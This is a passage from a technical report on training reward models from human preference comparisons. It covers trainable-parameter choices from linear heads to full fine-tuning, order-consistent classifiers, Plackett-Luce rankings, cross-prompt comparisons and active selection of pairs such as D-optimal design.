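One possible explanation is that real embeddings use few of their dimensions. If the outputs lay near a 10-dimensional curved surface inside the 2,048-dimensional space, a suitable theorem might replace $d=2{,}048$ with 10. Such theory exists for ordinary regression. Luo and colleagues cite work by Jiao and colleagues on data near low-dimensional surfaces and by Havrilla and Liao on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. But the bounds of Luo and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues both use the full dimension, so this remains a conjecture for reward models.

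Another explanation is that the true reward is close to linear in the embedding. At $n=40{,}000$ and $d=2{,}048$, the linear rate $d/n$ is 0.05, while the corresponding factor for an arbitrary smooth function is 0.98. If so, the comparisons only have to determine one direction in a space that the language model has already learned from ordinary text. That earlier training would supply most of the information that makes up for the missing comparisons, and the quality of the reward model would depend on whether the embedding represents what annotators care about.

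## How many parameters need to be trained?

A developer who doubts that the embedding represents what annotators care about can train it on the comparisons too, which means training more parameters than a linear head has. The usual designs train between a few thousand and several billion parameters, and all of them pass every output through the same trained parameters. They differ mainly in how much of the model stays fixed after pretraining, the earlier training on ordinary text.

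### From one weight vector to the whole network

The smallest design trains only the weights $w$ in $r=w\cdot x$. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with about 8 billion parameters, the head computes a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in the final state, with one weight per number, and adds a constant that cancels when two outputs are compared (Nadaf, 2026, *reward-lens*). If the rest of the model stays frozen, training on comparisons changes only how much each existing feature counts.

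Frozen features also determine which comparisons are informative about which outputs. Suppose the optimiser takes one step of size $\eta$ on a comparison with feature difference $z$. The predicted score gap of another pair, with feature difference $z'$, then changes by

$$\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot z)\big)\; z\cdot z'.$$

The gap grows if $z$ and $z'$ point the same way and does not change if they are at right angles. Pretraining fixes $z\cdot z'$ for every two pairs before any annotator starts work.

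A small neural network on the same embeddings can also combine features. Suppose people like short answers to simple questions and long answers to complicated ones. A linear head has one weight for length, and the complexity of the question cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the head can't represent this preference unless the embedding already contains a feature that combines length and complexity. A network with a hidden layer can learn that combination. So can boosted decision trees, which sort outputs by thresholds on the embedding's numbers, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Both methods take little compute, because a developer can run the language model once per output, store the embeddings and train many heads on them.

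Low-rank adapters change the language model itself. Much of a language model consists of large weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps each chosen matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, the result is

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{4096\times 8},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{8\times 4096}.$$

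The matrix $A$ reduces an input $h$ to 8 numbers, and $B$ turns those into a correction to $Wh$. Training normally starts with $B=0$, so the model begins exactly as pretraining left it. The full matrix has $4096^2=16{,}777{,}216$ entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have $2\times4096\times8=65{,}536$, or 0.39% as many. A correction in an early layer passes through every later layer, so even a few adapters can change the embedding that reaches the head.

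Full fine-tuning trains every weight, starting from their pretrained values. The table compares the designs for a model with 8 billion parameters in 32 layers, trained on the 160,000 comparisons of HH-RLHF. The adapter counts are based on adapting two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each layer. The table omits boosted trees because they have no fixed number of parameters.

| Trained part | Trainable parameters | Parameters per comparison | Fixed by pretraining |
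|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 4,096 | 0.03 | all features |
| Network with two hidden layers of 256 units | 1.1 million | 7 | all features |
| Rank-8 adapters and a linear head | 4.2 million | 26 | the original matrices, but not the features |
| The whole model | 8 billion | 50,000 | the starting values |

Only the linear head has fewer parameters than there are comparisons. The other designs would not work if the ratio $d/n$ from the previous section determined how well every design learns.

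### Choosing an answer requires only the right order

A reward model used to pick an answer does not need accurate scores, so Sun and colleagues set a training goal they call order consistency. The learned score $\hat r$ must put any two outputs in the same order as the true score $r$, which means that $\hat r=h(r)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$.

Ranking responses correctly is enough for best-of-N sampling, where the system draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It may not be enough for training that raises an average score. Suppose three responses have true scores of 0, 1 and 3. A language model that gives the worst and the best response equally often averages 1.5, which is better than the 1 it would get by always giving the middle response. If the learned score is the square root of the true score, the ranking stays the same, but alternating between the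 worst and the best now averages about 0.87, which is lower than the middle response's score of 1.

Order consistency led Sun and colleagues to an alternative that drops the pairing. They turn each comparison into two separate examples, labelling the winner 1 and the loser 0. An ordinary binary classifier learns to predict the label from one output's embedding, and its log-odds serve as the score. The classifier thus estimates an output's chance of beating a typical opponent,

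$$P(i\text{ wins}) = \mathbb{E}_j\big[\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big],$$

where the average runs over the opponents $j$ that output $i$ might meet. This chance rises with $r_i$ as long as the outputs being ranked face the same mix of opponents. For example, if half the opponents score −2 and half score 2, then outputs with true scores of 0, 2 and 4 win 50%, 74% and 94% of the time. Their log-odds are 0, 1.05 and 2.74, so the order survives while the gaps change.

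When annotators compare randomly drawn responses, the responses to one prompt face the same mix of opponents. But ranking responses by win rate can fail across prompts, because a mediocre answer with terrible rivals may win more often than a good answer with excellent rivals.

Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee for any method that predicts the annotators' choices well. If the learned order matches at least a fraction $1-\delta\epsilon$ of the labels, with $\epsilon$ below 0.15, then it matches the true order in at least a fraction $1-4\epsilon-\kappa-\delta$ of comparisons. Here $\kappa$ limits how often annotators may fall short of a required accuracy. The guarantee is too weak for realistic labels, so the case for the classifier depends on experiments. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, no model can match more than 95% of new ones, so $\delta\epsilon$ is at least 0.05 and $4\epsilon+\delta$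 is at least 0.89. The theorem then guarantees a correct order in at most 11% of comparisons, whereas coin tosses would achieve 50%.

### Over 12,000 runs on stored embeddings

For those experiments, Sun and colleagues used the prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, about 42,000 training prompts in each. The responses came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and from a version of each that the researchers had fine-tuned on demonstrations by GPT-4. Each of these six models generated 10 responses per training prompt. A stronger, openly available reward model simulated the annotator. The researchers treated its scores $r$ as the truth and made its labels correct with probability $\sigma(\beta\,|r_i-r_j|)$, so labels were wrong more often when the two scores were close. Varying $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10 gave error rates from 38% down to 5%. They trained on 5,000 to 40,000 labels.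 Each label compared two responses to the same prompt, except in runs that tested comparisons across prompts.

They compared a Bradley-Terry network, a classifier network and a boosted-tree classifier, all trained on embeddings from a frozen Gemma 2B. To test each reward model, they generated 500 responses to each of roughly 2,300 test prompts per dataset and used the reward model to choose one response per prompt. They then measured how much higher the stronger reward model scored the chosen responses than the language model's ordinary ones. With five random seeds per setting, they did over 12,000 runs.

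The classifiers did better overall. With $\beta=1$ they beat the Bradley-Terry network at every dataset size, and their performance dropped less as label errors increased, though Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' advantage at $\beta=1$ is surprising because the simulated annotator then followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. But the researchers used one default configuration for each method without tuning it to the setting, so part of the difference may come from defaults that happened to suit the classifiers.

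Human labels may also contain systematic errors, such as a consistent preference for long answers, which this simulation leaves out. Every reward model used the same frozen embeddings, so the runs compare ways of training a head but don't measure what fine-tuning would add.

### Frozen and fine-tuned models on the same data

*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping group of researchers, did compare heads with fine-tuned models. It again used Anthropic's two datasets and simulated labels, this time with 500 to 10,000 comparisons and error rates from about 5% to 45%. The heads were boosted trees and a three-layer network, trained on embeddings from Gemma 2B. With 2,048 inputs and 256 hidden units, the network had fewer than 0.6 million parameters. The fine-tuned models were the older language model GPT-2 and Gemma 2B with rank-8 adapters.

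On the harmless data, the heads matched the adapted Gemma model. They also matched or beat it when labels were few or very noisy. On the helpful data, the adapted model did better and benefited more from additional and cleaner labels. The heads also used Gemma 2B embeddings, so the difference on the helpful data suggests that adapting the features recovered useful information. The heads always beat GPT-2, but that comparison is less informative about freezing because GPT-2 is a much weaker base model.

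The heads took far less time to train. With 10,000 training and 4,000 evaluation examples, the boosted trees took 8 seconds on an ordinary processor and the small network took 28. The adapted Gemma model took 4,755 seconds on a graphics processor. The researchers had an interest in this result because their paper argues for embedding-based research, but they acknowledge that fine-tuning can do better when labels are rich and clear.

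Other recent comparisons favour fine-tuning more clearly. *Less is Enough* (2026), a paper on generating diverse training data, tested reward models on RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs whose four parts cover easy chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Adapters consistently brought larger improvements than training only the head. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) reports a similar pattern for product recommendation with a 3-billion-parameter language model. Training a small network on top of the frozen model worked reasonably well, but training both together did much better in every domain. That language model also reasons about the candidates before scoring them, so fine-tuning could improve its reasoning as well as its features.

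*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares adapters with full fine-tuning on a related task, deciding whether a prompt is safe. Each model has a trained head but learns from labels on single prompts instead of comparisons. The table includes a decoder, which processes text from left to right, and an encoder, which uses the context on both sides of each word. The first results column gives the AUC on the kind of data used in training. AUC is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one. Each value in this column is the reference model's AUC of 0.862 plus the difference reported in the paper. The other columns give scores on two outside datasets.

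| Model and method | AUC on familiar data | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, adapters | 0.871 | 54.5 | 75.4 |
| Decoder, full fine-tuning | 0.896 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| Encoder, adapters | 0.915 | 63.8 | 79.1 |
| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 0.927 | 69.6 | 82.4 |

Full fine-tuning did better in every column, including on unfamiliar data, where overfitting should hurt most. With the decoder, the differences on unfamiliar data are about the same size as the variation between random seeds. With the encoder, the 5.8-point lead on WildJailbreak is about twice that variation. The choice between encoder and decoder mattered more than the choice between adapters and full fine-tuning.

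### Very small reward models

The size of the language model and the number of weights to train are separate choices. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) fine-tuned encoders with 150 million and 400 million parameters on public preference data, then tested them on RewardBench, merging its two chat parts. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the preferred answer.

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
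|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate small encoder for each domain | 150 million | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 |
| A separate larger encoder for each domain | 400 million | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| One larger encoder for all domains | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

The 400-million-parameter specialist scored slightly higher on reasoning than a model 175 times its size, but well below it on chat. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations beforehand raised its chat score to 83.9%, which suggests that the features were partly responsible for the low score.

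The comparison with the large model is uneven. Pan's models receive both answers at once and fill in a blank with the number of the better one, while RewardBench normally has a reward model score each answer separately. Seeing both answers lets a model check one against the other, but it returns only a choice between them, with no score for either. It is therefore not a reward model by this report's definition, and reinforcement learning could not use its output directly as a score. Pan also tried a conventional scoring head on the encoder, which performed worse.

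For reasoning, Pan got the best results with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. DoRA clearly beat full-rank fine-tuning, which is the opposite of the result for prompt safety. Pan also froze some of the lower layers but did not test each technique's contribution separately.

Nadaf applied the final head to the intermediate states of two 8-billion-parameter reward models and recorded where the score gap between two answers first reached half its final size. This happened 90% to 93% of the way through the layers in the Skywork model and 64% to 78% of the way through in ArmoRM. But a component's contribution to the score did not predict the effect of swapping its activity between the two answers. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. The late rise in the score gap therefore does not show that the early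 layers are unimportant, so it does not explain why they can stay frozen.

Even smaller scoring models can work when the features already contain the information needed. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) presents SWIFT, a small model that scores a solution from the internal states of the language model that wrote it. A linear function of these states could identify correct reasoning with high accuracy. SWIFT needed little training data and outperformed conventional reward models with less than 0.005% as many parameters, or under 400,000 compared with 8 billion. These results concern correctness, and other qualities that annotators value may be harder to read from internal states.

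### Do fewer trained parameters mean less overfitting?

For a linear head with enough comparisons, the error grows with the number of weights. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives another argument for training only the head, which is that the language model has already learned general features from a huge amount of text, whereas the head depends entirely on the preference data. The paper also cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) and later work, which found that retraining only the last layer on a smaller dataset can make a network more robust. But retraining the last layer of a network already trained on the task is different from putting a new head on a general language model, whose features have never been adapted to preferences.

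A linear head can overfit too. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, trained one on 2,048 features from a frozen Llama model, with as few as 800 comparisons in some runs. The infinite weights described in the previous section are a danger with so few comparisons, and a penalty on the weights raised test accuracy by at least 3%. The same kind of penalty on the last layer improved full fine-tuning by 0.9%. Freezing the model therefore doesn't prevent overfitting, but these figures don't show that it causes more, because the linear heads had far fewer comparisons to learn from.

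Beyond linear heads, the number of parameters is a poor measure of the risk of overfitting. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the error in the parameters shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{d/n}$, even for nonlinear reward models. The theorem requires the comparisons to provide information about every direction in which the parameters can move, which is impossible with fewer comparisons than parameters. With adapters, the condition fails however many comparisons there are. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves $BA$ and every score unchanged, so no data can determine the two matrices separately. This ambiguity is harmless, because any parameters that produce the right scores will do. But it means we can't use the theorem to judge whether adapters overfit more than a frozen head.

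The experiments do not support a simple rule either. In *Reusing Embeddings*, the small network had over 1,000 parameters per comparison on the smallest datasets and still matched or beat the adapted language model. This result is consistent with the idea that training fewer parameters helps when data are scarce, but it also shows that a model can be useful with far more parameters than comparisons.

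Freezing can also cause errors that don't show up as a gap between training and test accuracy, the usual sign of overfitting. Suppose that in half of all comparisons, the two answers differ only in whether their cited source exists, and that the frozen embedding is the same for both. Any head, however large, will give these answers equal scores and be right half the time. If it is right in 90% of the other comparisons, its overall accuracy is 70%, both on the training data and on new data. Training on more comparisons would leave the accuracy at 70%, because the head would still receive identical embeddings for the two answers. Full fine-tuning could do better, since the two texts differ and the trained layers could learn to preserve that difference.

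Different texts probably rarely have identical embeddings. More often, the distinction between them will be faint or mixed with other features. A larger head can separate some mixed features, and more comparisons can justify the large weight that a faint feature needs. To check whether the features are limiting performance, developers can train a head on a frozen model and an adapted model on growing samples of the same comparisons. If the head stops improving on new comparisons while the adapted model keeps improving, the features are the likely limit. The helpful data in *Reusing Embeddings* show signs of this at just 10,000 comparisons.

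## Which comparisons tell the model most?

Developers choose which outputs annotators compare, as well as which parameters to train. An annotator can rank several responses instead of judging one pair, which provides more information than a single comparison.

### Rankings of several outputs

The Plackett-Luce model multiplies the probabilities of successively picking the best output left. If we number the outputs from best to worst, the whole ranking has probability

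$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_k}+e^{r_{k+1}}+\dots+e^{r_K}}.$$

Suppose outputs A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The annotator picks A as the best of the three with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0)=0.665$. With two outputs left, the formula is the Bradley-Terry formula, and the annotator prefers B to C with probability $e^1/(e^1+e^0)=0.731$. The annotator therefore gives the correct order with probability $0.665\times0.731=0.49$.

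Multiplying the probabilities of the three pairwise results gives $0.731\times0.731\times0.881=0.47$ instead. The two figures differ because the pairs in a ranking are not independent. Independent comparisons can form a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, but a ranking cannot. With these scores, independent comparisons would form a circle in one direction or the other 13% of the time.

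Fang and colleagues describe a process that would produce exactly these rankings. The annotator adds an independent random error from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, to each output's score and sorts the outputs by the totals. The model also assumes that adding an output to the list leaves the odds between the others unchanged, an assumption that near-duplicates can violate.

A ranking of nine outputs gives the order of 36 pairs, but there are only $9!=362{,}880$ possible rankings, so it carries at most $\log_2 362{,}880\approx 18.5$ bits of information. Thirty-six independent comparisons could carry up to 36 bits. The ranking carries less because the order of the eight pairs of adjacent outputs determines the order of the other 28.

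### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Developers can train on a ranking of $K$ responses with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by splitting it into all its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. OpenAI did this in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Each response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so shuffling made the model train on the same text in up to eight separate updates. They instead kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, so each response contributed to only one update per pass. This also saved computation, because the model processed each response once instead of once per pair.

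In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared splitting with fitting the Plackett-Luce likelihood directly. They assumed the true reward is linear in $d$ known features. With $n$ rankings, both methods have an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the directions the data cover. Their bound for the Plackett-Luce method has an extra factor of $K^2$, but they attribute this to a loose proof. With many rankings, the Plackett-Luce method has the smaller variance. They confirmed this in simulations with three random features and 10 to 500 rankings of four or nine outputs. The method's advantage was larger with nine outputs.

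When outputs are evenly matched and the dataset is large, fitting the Plackett-Luce likelihood to a ranking of $K$ outputs gives as much information as $2(K-h_K)$ independent comparisons of randomly chosen pairs among them, where $h_K=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$. Splitting the ranking into pairs lowers the equivalent number of comparisons to $3K(K-1)/(2K+2)$ when $K>2$.

| Outputs ranked | Pairs | Maximum bits | Worth in independent comparisons, Plackett-Luce | Worth when split |
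|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting a ranking of nine outputs into its 36 pairs loses about an eighth of the information, a small sacrifice for a simpler loss function. Treating these pairs as independent comparisons is a more serious mistake, because the true standard errors are 1.8 times as large as those calculated this way.

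Rankings also provide more information for each response an annotator reads. Nine responses read in pairs yield 4.5 comparisons, while a ranking of the same nine is worth 10.8 comparisons even when split. But ranking is harder than choosing between two responses. Zhu and colleagues cite research on the limits of human memory, including Saaty and Ozdemir's recommendation to compare no more than seven options at once.

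### When a prompt's own offset matters

Like single comparisons, rankings within one prompt can't reveal an offset that all its answers share. The offset doesn't affect the choice among those answers, but it matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. Suppose a system sends a question to a human expert whenever its best answer scores below 2. If the best answer to a hard question scores 1, the system sends that question to the expert. Adding 5 points to all answers to the question fits the comparisons equally well, but the system would then answer it without help. The same problem affects a developer who builds a training set from all outputs above a fixed score.

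Reinforcement learning is less sensitive to the offset. The language model can't choose its prompts, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer is best. The offset can still add noise to training unless the algorithm subtracts an average or predicted score for each prompt.

Zhu and colleagues use a small example to show how the offset affects uncertainty. One prompt has two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so their difference is $(0,1)$. Comparing them repeatedly determines the second weight but gives no information about the first. Without regularisation, the uncertainty in each response's score is unlimited, but the uncertainty in the difference between the scores is finite and shrinks with more labels. They therefore recommend measuring scores relative to a reference point, such as the most common feature vector in the data,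 before penalising responses for uncertain scores.

Sharing parameters partly determines the offsets by assuming that a feature such as correctness has the same weight for every prompt. Checking this assumption against data requires annotators to compare answers to different prompts.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Sun and colleagues argue that cross-prompt comparisons also produce more accurate labels. Annotators make more mistakes when two outputs are close in value, and a language model's answers to the same prompt tend to be close. Answers to different prompts also differ in average quality, so the gaps between them are larger.

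Their theorem shows that labels for random cross-prompt pairs are on average at least as accurate as labels for random same-prompt pairs, under two conditions. The scores of responses to each prompt must follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak, whose centre and spread may vary between prompts. The chance of a correct label must also rise with the true score gap, but at a decreasing rate.

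They calculate how large the effect can be when scores are normally distributed. If an annotator labels a pair correctly with probability $\sigma(|r_i-r_j|)$, and the scores of responses to one prompt have a variance of 1, then 67.5% of same-prompt labels are correct. If the prompts' average scores are also normally distributed with a variance of 1, the scores of randomly chosen outputs have a variance of 2, and 72.5% of cross-prompt labels are correct. This rises to 77.8% if the prompts' averages have a variance of 3.

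Sun and colleagues tested this with the simulated annotator from their earlier experiments. With 40,000 labels, cross-prompt comparisons gave better reward models than same-prompt comparisons on both the helpful and the harmless data. To find out why, they scored ten responses to each prompt with the model that supplied the labels and built two artificial datasets. One paired the two middle-ranked responses to each prompt, which were close in quality. The other paired the best response with the worst.

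Same-prompt comparisons of middle-ranked responses often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped most in that case. With the best and worst responses, cross-prompt comparisons helped little but did no clear harm. Randomly chosen responses to the same prompt were almost as close in score as the middle-ranked ones, so ordinary reward datasets may have the same weakness.

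Cross-prompt pairs can help so much because they can differ in features that same-prompt pairs share. Suppose a language model answers every easy question correctly and every hard question wrongly. Two answers to the same question then never differ in correctness, so same-prompt comparisons can't determine the reward model's weight on correctness. But if half the questions are easy, half of all random cross-prompt pairs have one correct and one wrong answer.

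But the correct answers in this example all belong to easy questions, so the reward model could learn to score answers by how easy the question is instead of whether they are correct. That score would be useless for choosing among answers to one question. A same-prompt comparison avoids this by holding the question fixed. Real data would rarely be so extreme, but answers to easier questions are usually correct somewhat more often.

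The experiments may also overstate the benefit because the labels came from a model. The simulated annotator converts any two scores into a label, even if the scores belong to answers to different prompts. A person asked whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof may have no common scale for the two, and may judge the questions instead of the answers. The theorem excludes this difficulty by assuming that the chance of a correct label depends only on the score gap. If the labelling model was itself trained on same-prompt comparisons, as most reward models are, its training data did not determine the offsets between prompts. The same model also judged the results, so the experiments don't test whether people would agree with its offsets.

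### The most informative score gap

Sun and colleagues' convergence result seems to contradict their argument for larger score gaps. In that result, the error in a predicted gap grows when one output almost always wins, and they conclude that annotators should compare outputs relatively close in score. The theorem on cross-prompt comparisons concerns the number of correct labels, but a correct label can be uninformative if it was predictable.

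Suppose two outputs differ only in one feature, by $z$, and that feature has weight $w$. The score gap is $g=wz$, and one comparison gives information $z^2p(1-p)$ about $w$, where $p=\sigma(g)$. For a given weight, this is proportional to $g^2p(1-p)$, which the table shows as a share of its maximum.

| Score gap | Chance that the better output wins | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 13% |
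| 1 | 73% | 45% |
| 2 | 88% | 96% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 38% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1% |

A label is mostly noise when the gap between the outputs in the feature is small, and it adds little information when the gap is so large that the better output would win for almost any plausible weight. If comparing across prompts increased a typical gap from 0.5 to 2, each label would be about seven times as informative, but increasing the gap from 2 to 5 would remove 60% of the information.

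### How an algorithm picks the next pair

In active learning, an algorithm uses the current reward model to choose which pairs annotators label next. It scores a pool of unlabelled pairs by how useful their labels would be and sends the highest-scoring pairs to annotators. It then retrains the model on the new labels and chooses again.

A standard measure of usefulness comes from the matrix $H=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,z_kz_k^\top$, which also gave the standard errors of the shared weights. The larger its determinant, the smaller the region of weights that are consistent with the data. Choosing comparisons to maximise this determinant is called D-optimal design. For one additional comparison with feature difference $z$ and predicted win probability $p$,

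$$\det\!\big(H+p(1-p)\,zz^\top\big)=\det(H)\,\big(1+p(1-p)\,z^\top H^{-1}z\big).$$

The best next pair is therefore the one with the largest $p(1-p) \cdot z^\top H^{-1}z$. The first factor is large when the result is hard to predict, and the second is large when the data leave the score gap uncertain.

The earlier 300 comparisons, 100 for each feature, gave politeness, concision and correctness weights of 0.99, 0.99 and 2.94. The table compares four candidates for the 301st.

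| Difference between the two answers | Predicted gap | $p(1-p)$ | $z^\top H^{-1}z$ | Increase in $\det(H)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is polite | 0.99 | 0.197 | 0.051 | 1.0% |
| One is correct | 2.94 | 0.048 | 0.211 | 1.0% |
| One is correct, polite and concise | 4.93 | 0.007 | 0.312 | 0.2% |
| One is correct, the other polite and concise | 0.96 | 0.201 | 0.312 | 6.3% |

The last pair is about six times as informative as one more pair of the kind already collected. Its answers differ in all three features, but their advantages nearly cancel, so the label shows how people trade correctness against style. The pair in which one answer has every advantage is less informative, even though it differs in the same features, because its result is almost certain.

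Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied D-optimal design to neural reward models. Their reward model was a small network on frozen embeddings, and they used the output of its last hidden layer as the features $z$. They retrained the whole network after each batch of labels, so the features changed too. Finding the best batch exactly would require checking too many combinations, so they approximated it by calculating how much the determinant would change if each candidate pair were given slightly less weight, and keeping the pairs with the largest effect.

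They compared eight selection methods on the helpful and harmless data, with responses from three language models and simulated labels. In the same-prompt experiments, each round drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs. The methods chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs per round. Some of them used only part of the product above:

- Entropy sampling picks pairs whose predicted result is closest to even, so it may choose two nearly identical answers.
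- Maximum difference picks the largest predicted score gaps, where the results are most predictable.
- Another method maximises the spread of the feature differences and ignores the predicted results.

D-optimal design gave the best rankings of new responses and the best picks from 500 candidates, and its results varied less between runs. A version that accounted for earlier labels did similarly well. Both improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, which takes little compute when only a small network needs training. Cross-prompt pairs made learning more efficient in most cases, especially for entropy sampling. Shen and colleagues caution that the method depends on embeddings that already contain useful features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that such methods rely on a local approximation to the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied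 how good this approximation is for deep networks.

### Learning the order instead of the weights

D-optimal design selects comparisons to estimate all the weights accurately, even where better accuracy would not change which answer wins. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose choosing comparisons that settle the order of each pair. Suppose the confidence interval for one pair's score gap runs from 1 to 5, and another pair's runs from −0.2 to 0.6. A method that only reduces uncertainty would select the first pair because its interval is much wider. But only the second pair's order is still unclear, because its interval includes zero.

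Their simple rule takes half the width of each pair's interval, subtracts the size of the estimated gap, and picks the pair with the largest result. The clear pair gets $2-3=-1$ and the unclear pair gets $0.4-0.2=0.2$, so the algorithm queries the unclear pair.

Zhao and Jun prove that this can save many labels. In their example, each of $d$ pairs depends on its own weight, and all the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number $\varepsilon$. A rule that reduces the widest uncertainty needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to settle every pair, because it spreads the labels over all the weights. Their rule needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these expressions are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

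The saving is largest because one pair is very hard to rank, and ranking it may not be worth much. With a gap of 0.1, the better answer wins only 52.5% of the time, and choosing the worse one loses only 0.1 points. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should represent the relative quality of all responses, not just find the best one. Their approach suits that goal better than it suits best-of-N sampling, where near-ties hardly matter.

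Zhao and Jun also present a more elaborate algorithm that adjusts the number of labels it uses to the difficulty of the dataset. The main term in its guarantee matches a theoretical lower limit up to a constant that depends on the largest score gap. This constant is about 1.2 if no gap exceeds 2 points, but about 19 if gaps reach 5. The algorithm must also ask annotators every question from its main rounds a second time, because the confidence intervals are valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions. The simple rule skips this step. They report that their methods used labels more efficiently than earlier ones on synthetic data and on real preference datasets.

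### Separating noise from ignorance

A prediction of 50% can mean that people disagree about the two outputs or that the reward model doesn't know which one they prefer. More labels help only in the latter case. The information-gain criterion separates the two by considering many plausible settings of the parameters $\theta$. It picks the pair whose label $y$ shares the most information with them:

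$$I(y;\theta)=\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathcal{H}(p_\theta)\big],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the win probability under $\theta$, and $\mathcal{H}(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of a result with probability $p$. If every plausible setting predicts 50%, the label gives no information about the parameters. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the label gives $1-0.47=0.53$ bits.

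This calculation requires samples of plausible parameters, which are hard to obtain for a large network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces a method, PreferenceEKF, to make such sampling practical for neural reward models. The method learns from comparisons of trajectories, which are sequences of states that an agent passes through, so its results may not carry over to text. Shen and colleagues point out that minimising uncertainty about the parameters is the same as D-optimal design when that uncertainty has the shape of a multidimensional bell curve.

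Information criteria can also be used to choose annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a framework that uses D-optimal design to select conversations and annotators together. If one annotator's win probabilities follow $\sigma(g)$ and another's follow $\sigma(2g)$, a label from the second gives about four times as much information about $g$ when the outputs are nearly tied.

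### How many labels does active selection save?

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest reductions in annotation. Its system estimates the quality of candidate responses, and the uncertainty of each estimate, before choosing which responses to send for annotation. The resulting datasets gave results comparable to or better than those from fixed selection rules, with as little as one sixth of the annotated data.

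The two selection methods that Melikidze and colleagues introduce favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. This looks like the opposite of what Zhao and Jun recommend, and Shen and colleagues found that picking the largest predicted gaps worked less well than D-optimal design. But Melikidze and colleagues had a different goal, which was to get data for fine-tuning language models, and they cite recent evidence that pairs with large gaps are good for this. The label for such a pair is usually correct, and the winner is a clearly better example for the language model to imitate. A reward model learns little from that label, though, if it already predicts the winner confidently.

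*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reaches the more sceptical conclusion in its title for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It compares random selection with an active method that picks prompts where the language model is uncertain, then filters the response pairs by the difference in their estimated rewards. Both methods get the same number of labels. The paper notes that a strong language model's own responses may already be a rich and relevant pool of candidates, which would leave less for a selection rule to improve.

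These results do not establish a typical saving for reward models. The figure of one sixth is a best case measured against fixed rules, and it applies to fine-tuning data. Shen and colleagues measured reward models directly, but with simulated labels. A developer can measure the saving on a project by labelling a random sample alongside the selected pairs and comparing reward models trained on equal numbers of each. The random sample also provides an unbiased test set, unlike the selected pairs, which the algorithm chose for being unusual.

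## Does scoring named attributes reduce the data needed?

Besides choosing more informative comparisons, a developer can manage with few labels by reducing what the reward model has to learn from them. When people compare two answers, they weigh attributes such as correctness, clarity and length. If the developer can score every output on these attributes by other means, the model only has to learn from the comparisons how much each attribute counts.

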